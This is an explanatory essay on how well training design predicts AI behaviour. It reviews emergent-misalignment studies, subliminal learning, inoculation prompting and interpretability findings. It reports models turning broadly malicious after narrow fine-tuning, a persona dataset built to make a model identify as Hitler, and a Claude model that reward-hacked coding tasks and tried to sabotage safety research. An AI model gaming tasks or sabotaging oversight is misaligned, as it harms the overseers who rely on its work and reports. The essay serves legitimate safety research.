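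The rate also depended on the model. Insecure code produced misaligned answers about 50% of the time in the newer GPT-4.1, and almost never in weaker models. Other researchers replaced the code with bad advice. The peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, as the Nature paper was then called, reports these rates from Chua and colleagues:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
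|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Bad legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Bad security advice | 51% | 14% |

All these percentages depend on the choice of questions. A referee for the journal pointed out that on 48 further questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The researchers responded with results for GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers much more often.

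### Whether anyone expected it

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to predict the outcome without telling them that there was a surprising result. Evans, who supervised the work, says in a 2026 podcast interview (80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*) that those researchers did not expect the result, and that he knows of no theory or argument that had predicted it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes the respondents as experts and the survey as pre-registered, meaning the team had put its plan on record beforehand.

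Pre-registration guards against hindsight bias, but Evans calls this "a little survey". The survey is good evidence that the result was not obvious to people in the field, but it does little to show that nobody could have worked it out in advance.

The same referee thought the result should not have surprised anyone. Researchers had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so a narrow dataset could plausibly switch refusal off everywhere. But the insecure-code models usually went on refusing, and the jailbroken models, which had stopped, did not recommend murder to people with marital problems. Someone who reasoned from the 2024 finding would have predicted the wrong kind of model. (The referee's first report had called the observation original.)

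A better objection is that developers build language models to generalise. A developer who trains a model to be polite about parking fines wants it to be polite about other subjects too. When Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, the model also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation, which they describe as predictable. On this view, a model that learns to do harm in code will also do harm elsewhere, and people were surprised only because they had not thought about it.

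The claim that models generalise correctly predicts that something will spread beyond insecure code, but not what. It does count against anyone who expected the model to learn only to write insecure code. But the 6,000 replies are all in code, contain no explanation, are faulty, and put the user at risk, and the model could have generalised any of these features. It might have become careless and started making mistakes in arithmetic and spelling. It might also have answered every question with a program, as happened when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had only been through pretraining. The claim fits all these outcomes equally well.

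It was also hard to foresee how far the effect would spread. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code affected GPT-4.1 strongly and weaker models hardly at all. Evans suggests that a model has to understand why the code is bad before it can generalise to other bad behaviour: the user did not ask for a security hole, may not notice it, and could be harmed by it. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the results, and he adds that he cannot fully explain the differences between models. The proportion of bad examples needed is just as hard to predict. In experiments at OpenAI, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, while 25% was enough with bad medical advice.

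### The assistant as a character

Most explanations start from the idea that a chatbot's replies are the lines of a character, the assistant. *Simulators* argued in 2022 that a model trained to predict text should use clues about who is writing. Fine-tuning on insecure code gives the model thousands of clues about the assistant.

Suppose three characters could have written the code. A careless programmer leaves a security hole in half of all programs. A villain does so every time and is harmful in everything else too. A specialist also does so every time but is otherwise kind and honest. If the starting odds are 1,000 to 10 to 1, in that order, each insecure program halves the careless programmer's odds relative to the other two. Ten in a row divide them by 1,024, which leaves odds of about 1 to 10 to 1 and makes the villain the most likely of the three. The villain remains ten times as likely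 as the specialist, as at the start, however much more code there is, because the two write the same programs.

These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning does not explicitly calculate odds. But Evans makes much the same argument, saying that someone malicious only in Python would be very strange and hardly occurs in the pretraining text. Predicting the outcome this way requires knowing the starting odds. Everybody now agrees that the villain was more probable than the specialist, but it is less clear that people would have said so beforehand or ruled out the careless programmer.

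One experiment supports the idea that a model attaches what it learns in fine-tuning to a character. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model that had never been through chatbot training on insecure code, and changed only the label on the speaker whose lines it had to write. Its answers were misaligned 58% of the time when the label was "Assistant" and 6% of the time when it was "User_2". When the model was fine-tuned on secure code instead, both figures were below 3%. The effect also appeared without a company's safety training, which many people had suggested was necessary.

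In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. One feature became much more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers than on right ones. The researchers searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated it and found quotations from war criminals, fictional villains and misogynists. They called it the "misaligned persona" feature. Raising its activity made the original model give misaligned answers, and lowering it made the fine-tuned models behave better, although the improvement was less complete for some datasets than for others.

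This is good evidence about what causes the behaviour, but it is limited as a forecast because the researchers measured the feature in models they had already fine-tuned. Measuring the feature during training could warn a developer before anyone thinks to test the model's advice on topics such as marriage. OpenAI mentions using such methods to anticipate a dataset's effects, but as future work.

Its researchers also found that 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misaligned answers to 0%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on the length of the replies. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. So even people who knew about the effect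 and had the data at first misread what made it go away.

### Trying the character idea on new data

OpenAI turned its explanation into a rule of thumb, which is to ask what sort of person would be good at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. This rule can be tested on datasets nobody has tried.

Evans's team did something close to this. They reasoned that if fine-tuning changes the assistant's character, data that contains nothing bad should be able to produce a bad character. They wrote 90 questions and answers about harmless matters, such as favourite music, that together fit Adolf Hitler. No single answer identifies him, since many people like Wagner, for example. The fine-tuned model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and produced answers about expanding Germany's territory, although the data did not cover politics. About 70 facts were also enough, and the method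 worked for US presidents too.

This result is the best evidence that the character idea can predict something new. The idea came first, the dataset was built to test it, and the trait that spread was the one the idea implied. Evans admits that the team "played around with things a bit" to get the result, so it shows that such an effect is possible, but not how often it would happen by chance.

Other cases fit the rule less well. The team fine-tuned models to answer with bird names that were common in the 19th century but are no longer used. Some models then behaved as if it were the 19th century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing old-fashioned views about women. The rule would have predicted this, but the team found it by accident while studying something else, and it does not happen with some models.

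Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to mathematics questions can also make it misaligned. Such answers could come from a weak student or from someone who is deliberately unhelpful. Evans favours the second explanation, which fits what happened. If the model had merely become bad at chemistry too, the first would have fitted just as well. The rule is useful for suggesting possibilities to test, but it often allows more than one character, and then an experiment is needed to find out which one the model adopts.

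### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

The claim that the villain is more probable than the specialist depends on what "more probable" means for a network trained by gradient descent. Soligo and colleagues tried to measure it. They first needed a network that had learned only the narrow lesson, such as one that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally.

Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss for any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The penalty was the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

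KL(P, Q) = Σ P · ln(P/Q)

The KL divergence is zero when the fine-tuned model and the original give every token the same probability. If one gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives both 0.5, it is 0.37. The narrow solution could be learned in this way, so the model was evidently capable of it, and ordinary fine-tuning led to a different solution for some other reason.

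The researchers could then compare the two solutions, each of which corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. In a model with 14 billion weights, they found the general direction, a list of 5,120 numbers, by subtracting the average activity on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and removing it from a fine-tuned model's activity stopped them. The directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated).

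Soligo and colleagues used three measures, which their seminar slides explain:

- **Efficiency** is how much a solution lowers the training loss for a given size of change to the weights. The general solution lowered it more.
- **Stability** is how little the loss suffers when someone disturbs the solution slightly. The general solution suffered less.
- **Significance** is how much a change of a given size alters the model's predictions on pretraining text. The general solution altered them more.

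The first two give a reason gradient descent might find the general solution. Training starts from the original model and moves in small steps, so it is likely to reach a solution that needs a small change before one that needs a large one. The third suggests that pretraining had already made the difference between good and bad characters important to the model, while "bad at medicine, good at everything else" had been of little use for predicting text. This is more specific than a general simplicity bias, since it identifies which of two solutions is easier for a particular model.

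But the researchers already knew the answer when they chose the measures, and they write in their slides, "We don't validate them for prediction." They also say that the measures lack a strong theoretical grounding, and that they did no pretraining experiments to check the idea about pretraining.

In a proper test, researchers would forecast the results before fine-tuning. Since different datasets lead to nearly the same general direction, they could take that direction from earlier experiments and base the forecast on how much it lowers the loss on a new dataset. If the forecasts were right both for datasets whose effects spread widely and for those whose effects did not, developers could learn something from these measurements that they could not learn from reading the data.

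### Naming the trait in the prompt

Tan and colleagues reduced the spread by putting an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example of insecure code. They fine-tuned as usual, then tested the model without the instruction. It still wrote insecure code, but nearly all of the broad misalignment was gone. They call the method inoculation prompting. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish and capitals data, the resulting model replied in English and often in capitals.

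The loss explains this result, which is surprising because one would expect a model told thousands of times that it is evil to become more so. Training puts a pressure of 1 − p on a token's score, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the pressure is 0.99, but it falls to 0.05 once the instruction has raised that probability to 0.95. Training then has little left to change, because the instruction already makes the model likely to use Spanish.

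This explanation fits the earlier control in which users asked for insecure code for a class. The request makes the insecure reply unsurprising, so training on it should change the model's character less. Tan and colleagues already knew that result, so it can't count as a prediction, but they also tested the idea on something new.

Researchers trained a small model to write in capitals when its instructions said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when they said "You are Bob". If inoculation works by making a trait less surprising, instructions that rely on this invented association should work only after the model has learned it, and the researchers found that they did. A placebo that closely resembled an effective instruction about faulty code, but left out the fault, had no such effect. Of the three explanations for emergent misalignment discussed here, this one has the clearest successful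 prediction, though the prediction is about how to stop a trait from spreading when someone already knows which trait to name.

Some results still puzzled the researchers. After inoculation, the prompt "You write insecure code" could bring back broadly misaligned answers, although it had not been used in training and contains no instruction to be evil. In later work, Evans's team found that inoculated models can look almost fully aligned on ordinary questions but misbehave when a prompt resembles the original training data.

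Diluting bad data with good data can leave a similar gap. The team fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal, except that the ones with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A developer who knew about the poisoned fish might have tested the model on recipes, and perhaps on fish, but probably wouldn't have thought to test it on shipping.

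### Owls and numbers

In the cases so far, someone who read the data closely could have found or guessed the trait that spread. That was not possible with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They removed any sequences that might be associated with owls and fine-tuned another model on the rest. That model then preferred owls about 60% of the time.

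The effect depended on both models coming from the same base model. The numbers did not pass on the preference between a GPT model and Meta's Llama. The numbers therefore probably had no hidden meaning, since Llama was trained on much the same internet text and should have picked it up too.

A small calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at zero. Its preference for owls is u + 2v, and its tendency to choose certain numbers is 3u + v. Training it by gradient descent to prefer owls moves each weight in proportion to its effect on that preference, say to u = 0.1 and v = 0.2. This raises the preference for owls to 0.5, but it also raises the tendency to choose those numbers to 0.5, although the training didn't target it.

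A second copy of the original model trains only to match that number habit. Each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the numbers, reaching u = 0.15 and v = 0.05, which gives 3u + v = 0.5. The copy's preference for owls is then 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so half of the preference has transferred through training on the numbers.

In a model with a different starting point, the same two weights might have different effects. If its preference for owls were v − 2u, the same training on numbers would lower that preference by 0.25.

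If both copies start the same, the second copy's liking can't fall in this calculation, whatever the coefficients are. The change is proportional to the square of the overlap between the two sets of effects (here 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5), and a square can't be negative. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar theorem for real networks. They showed that if a student model has the same starting weights as another model, a small enough step of training on that model's outputs does not move the student away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

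The theorem covers one small training step, while fine-tuning takes many, and the theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. Nobody could have calculated the 60% from it. Evans says he does not really know why a liking for owls affects the numbers a model writes. Still, the theorem supports a useful warning that a developer who trains a model on the output of a closely related model may pass on that model's habits. The warning relies on knowledge of the training recipe, not the content of the data. To know which habits to look for, the developer still has to test the model that wrote the data.

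### Predicting from earlier experiments

Once researchers knew about emergent misalignment, they could make forecasts by analogy, much as developers use small training runs to predict the loss of a large one. Anthropic tested whether the effect would also occur in conditions closer to its own training. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which the model could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

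The analogy held there, but it is not reliable. The peer review file describes a comparable experiment at OpenAI in which fine-tuning a model to cheat on real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

An analogy with the original controls also failed. AI companies train some internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to find out how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. The jailbroken models of 2025, which served as controls, had learned to do much the same thing without becoming broadly misaligned, so a developer who knew that result had some reason to think such training would not cause broad misalignment. According to Evans, however, Anthropic's models of this kind became somewhat misaligned, which the company had not intended and did not notice while using them to help develop the next generation.

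## What looking inside a model adds to knowing its design

The right test would have revealed the misalignment in Anthropic's internal models, but someone has to think of a test before running it. Interpretability researchers hope to find things that nobody thought to test for by studying a model's weights and internal activity. One can judge how much this adds by asking whether someone with only the training recipe could have worked out each finding.

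### Numbers on a helix

Web text contains many sums, and a model that completes them correctly has a lower loss. Someone who knows the training objective can therefore expect a large language model to learn some addition, but can't predict how it will add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights and tested each on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. In all three, the vectors for the numbers lay roughly on a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Height along the helix corresponds to the size of the number, and the angle around it repeats at regular intervals. The models used several such angles, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

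To add, the models appear to turn the dials, much as the small networks did with hours on a clock. For 36 + 59, the positions are:

| Numbers in a full turn | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The largest dial would be enough if the model could read it exactly. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the smaller dials make up for imprecise readings. As a rough check, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers using their positions on the line. Although the fit was very good, this method got less than 20% of answers below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

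They also tested whether the models use the helix. For example, they might run GPT-J on 20 + 59, replace its activity for "20" with the point on the fitted helix for 36, and measure how much the score for "95" rises. At the most effective layer, the score rose by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they copied the real activity for the number. The fitted helix has only nine components, while the real activity has 4,096. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activity did about as much damage as removing all the activity for that number.

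The helix also helped explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. These errors seem to arise when the model turns the position on the helix into scores for possible answers. The scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score highly. The errors don't seem to come from failing to carry, since that would make answers that are 10 too low especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and they were not.

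Knowing the design would have helped with part of this. All three models read each number below 100 as a single token, so they don't receive its digits separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that Gemma 2 9B, which splits numbers into digits, must need an additional procedure. But nobody had derived the helix or the errors of 10 from a model's design.

### One sum through two paths

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for the original, with 30 million features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then changed the corresponding activity in Claude itself to see whether its output changed as expected.

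For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- **The rough path** starts from features for the approximate size of each number. These activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92.
- **The exact path** starts from features for the last digits. These activate a stored entry for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

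The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95. Since 95 is closer, the two paths together give the right answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to write such explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The training objective would have been a good basis for predicting the explanation, since people describe carrying when they explain addition, but a poor one for predicting how the model adds.

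The exact path also shows that memorisation and general patterns can work together. Claude has memorised sums of single digits, and it also uses them outside arithmetic exercises. The memorised entry for 6 + 9 was active when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Testing Claude only on sums would not have revealed that it uses the same mechanism to date journal articles.

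Claude can also use both a shortcut and a longer procedure to answer the same question. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could have memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin", or it could work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude does both. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the step of identifying the state affected the answer.

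It is less clear whether the two studies of addition found the same method. Turning a ten-step dial by 6 and looking up 6 + 9 in a table give the same last digit, and the researchers used different tools on different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite a rival account, in which models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. They could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines the two helices into one, so this central part of their account is still a hypothesis.

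### Planning a rhyme

A language model predicts one token at a time, so Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to write a rhyming couplet word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the wording in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break. The evidence for planning is good in these cases, but the researchers found planned words in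 only about half of the poems studied. They don't know whether their method missed the others or the model sometimes writes without a plan.

The objective never ruled planning out. It scores every word of the line, and people who write verse choose the earlier words with the rhyme in mind. Suppose that 60% of suitable second lines end in "rabbit" and 40% in "habit", and that the third word is "like" in half of the "rabbit" lines and a tenth of the "habit" lines. The best probability for "like" is then

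0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

A model can get close to this probability by considering both endings. A model that ignores them may give "like" only the probability it has in verse generally, which could be much lower. These figures are invented, but they show why considering a later word can help a model predict the next one.

The architecture makes this possible too. Later positions can use attention to read what the model computes at the line break, so gradient descent adjusts that computation to improve predictions further along the line. A comment on the forum LessWrong about *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives a smaller example, in which a model predicts that "astronomer" is coming and selects the preceding word to fit.

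Someone who knew only the design could therefore have argued that planning would be useful, but could not have known whether this model plans, how many endings it considers or where in the text it considers them. People who took "it only predicts the next word" as proof that the model could not plan had misunderstood the design.

### The board behind the moves

Nobody knows exactly what process a model would have to represent to predict ordinary text well. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, avoided this problem by using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a person needs to know what is on the board.

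Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model saw only the names of the squares played, such as "A4", and learned to predict the next one. Nothing in the data described the board or the rules. On new games, the move it rated most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

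The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicted the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Their best probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, while probes on an untrained network were wrong about a quarter of the time. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so they also changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's predictions were then mostly legal moves on the altered board.

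The successful probe was non-linear, and simpler linear probes did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network labels discs "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, up from about 75%. Adding a single vector to the network's activity could then change a disc's owner in its representation of the board. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions had an average of 2.72 errors without this change and 0.10 with it.

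A network that tracks the board can find legal moves in a sequence it has never seen, as it did after the missing opening. Its predictions still fit the board even when the researchers produced boards that no legal game reaches. But tracking the board doesn't fully explain the predictions, because late in a game the network often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board can first be read. Nanda and colleagues think it may use simpler rules once few squares are empty.

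### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would use what it had learned when given a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the planets' positions at regular intervals, it predicted where they would be next. On systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

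Newton's law says that the gravitational force between two bodies is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict forces, giving it only a small share of the true values for our own solar system. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have been able to fill in the rest, but its predictions were poor.

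They also fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, and had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and speeds, they recovered the correct law every time.

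Their Othello networks had a similar weakness. After fine-tuning to report the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. The pretraining objective helps explain this, because two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction. Pretraining still helped. After fine-tuning to say which colour had more discs, a transformer pretrained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

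These results are compatible with those of Li and Nanda, because a network can represent the board well enough to find legal moves without relying on that representation when it learns something else from a few examples. The probes give some reason to trust predictions about new games of the same kind, but the results of Vafa and colleagues are more relevant to using the network for a different task.

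Part of the failure with gravity came from the design. The orbit network read each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. These started with unrelated random vectors, so the design did not encode that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise during training to stop small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could read.

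They varied this last setting because, over short intervals, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from its current and previous ones. A network with a longer record could instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Using linear probes, Liu and colleagues measured how accurately they could read off quantities from each approach (1 is perfect):

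| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

One number in the design therefore determined which description was clearest inside the network. This strongly supports the view that training conditions explain what a network learns, and the researchers chose the experiment by reasoning about the design. But they had to look inside to find out that the network with the longer record had learned something like Kepler's method. That network also made better long-range predictions, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have preferred the one that represented gravity less well.

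The two methods should give different predictions on new inputs. If a passing star pulled on the planet, a network that continued the old ellipse would predict the wrong path, while one that calculated forces might adapt. Liu and colleagues only speculate about such cases. They also used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues did, and being able to read the force with a probe does not prove that the network uses it.

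Vafa and colleagues gave a related test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text surely contained Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems and is weak evidence about current models.

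### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

More recently, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a structure in a large language model that no developer specified. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't do so straight away. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts.

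The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say it lies in a band of the model's middle layers. Once the concept "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers kept Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost more complex abilities.

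The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a small part of mental activity becomes available for reporting, reasoning and other uses, while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this theory with language models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the paper's result neither demonstrates subjective experience in Claude nor rules it out.

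Part of the finding follows from how the lens works. It selects representations by their effect on output, so we would expect the model to be able to put them into words. Any language model must also have some internal activity that leads to words. But the design did not imply that many kinds of reasoning would use the same representations while grammar and simple recall would not need them, since a transformer is not designed with a shared space for this purpose.

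The evidence is also new. Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary while Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. The exchange probably improved the experiments, but it also means their commentary was not a fully independent check.

### What the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, so the clear mechanisms they describe make Claude seem better understood than it is. Even in the successful cases, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

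The replacement model that researchers study in place of the original only approximates it. They add terms to make up the difference, but cannot interpret them. The replacement also uses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. When Claude had to name the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step seemed to work by changing these patterns, which the method could not show. A trace can also suggest a chain of steps that doesn't exist in the original, so the researchers give most weight to experiments that change Claude's actual output.

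A mechanism found on one task may not explain how a model does another. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, the helix worked nearly as well as the full activity for subtracting 23, but it did worse than a general statistical summary of that activity for whole-number division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. The model may also represent numbers in another way that matters for these tasks. The account of addition fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, perhaps because its feed-forward layers have a different design.

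These gaps matter most when researchers look for something dangerous and find nothing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden problem, and a check finds such problems one time in four and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls only to

0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

The numbers are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own method. They say that finding no problem should only slightly change someone's opinion of a model's safety.

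### Predictions from inspection

By Sharkey and colleagues' practical standard of understanding, inspecting a model would be most useful when it predicts what the model will do on an input before anyone runs it. There are few clear examples of this. Kantamneni and Tegmark explained GPT-J's errors of 10 after seeing them, and OpenAI found its "misaligned persona" feature in models it had already fine-tuned.

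Researchers' best predictions from looking inside a model are about what happens when they deliberately change its activity. They used the rules of Othello to calculate which moves should become legal after they changed a disc in the network's internal representation of the board, and the network's predictions largely agreed. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their groups of features before measuring the effects of changing them, which makes it harder to fit the labels to the results. These experiments test whether a mechanism is real, but they don't show that a researcher could examine a model and list the ordinary questions it will get wrong.

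Some of this information may still help predict what a model will do. Someone who knew about the shared entry for 6 + 9 could predict that damaging it would affect journal dates as well as sums. To predict real mistakes this way, a researcher would have to find a faulty mechanism and work out which inputs use it. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses the entry in astronomical tables and accounts as well as in citations, but they leave for future work the question of how it recognises when to add in all these settings.

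### Knowing where to look

Interpretability researchers also use their knowledge of a model's design to choose what to examine. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the dial of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. Li and colleagues could check their probe because the rules of Othello let them calculate the correct board. Liu and colleagues point out that a probe finds only what someone has thought to look for, so a network that used an unfamiliar law of physics might look like one that had learned nothing.

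Lindsey and colleagues designed their method to depend less on such guesses. They think it revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, though they did not record their expectations beforehand. The method still depends on knowledge of the architecture, because they had to know which layers to replace and how information can move between positions.

The architecture can also rule out explanations before anyone examines the weights. A person following a game of Othello would probably update the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about one layer per move to do the same. Their network had eight layers and games could last 60 moves, so it had to work out the board in some other way.
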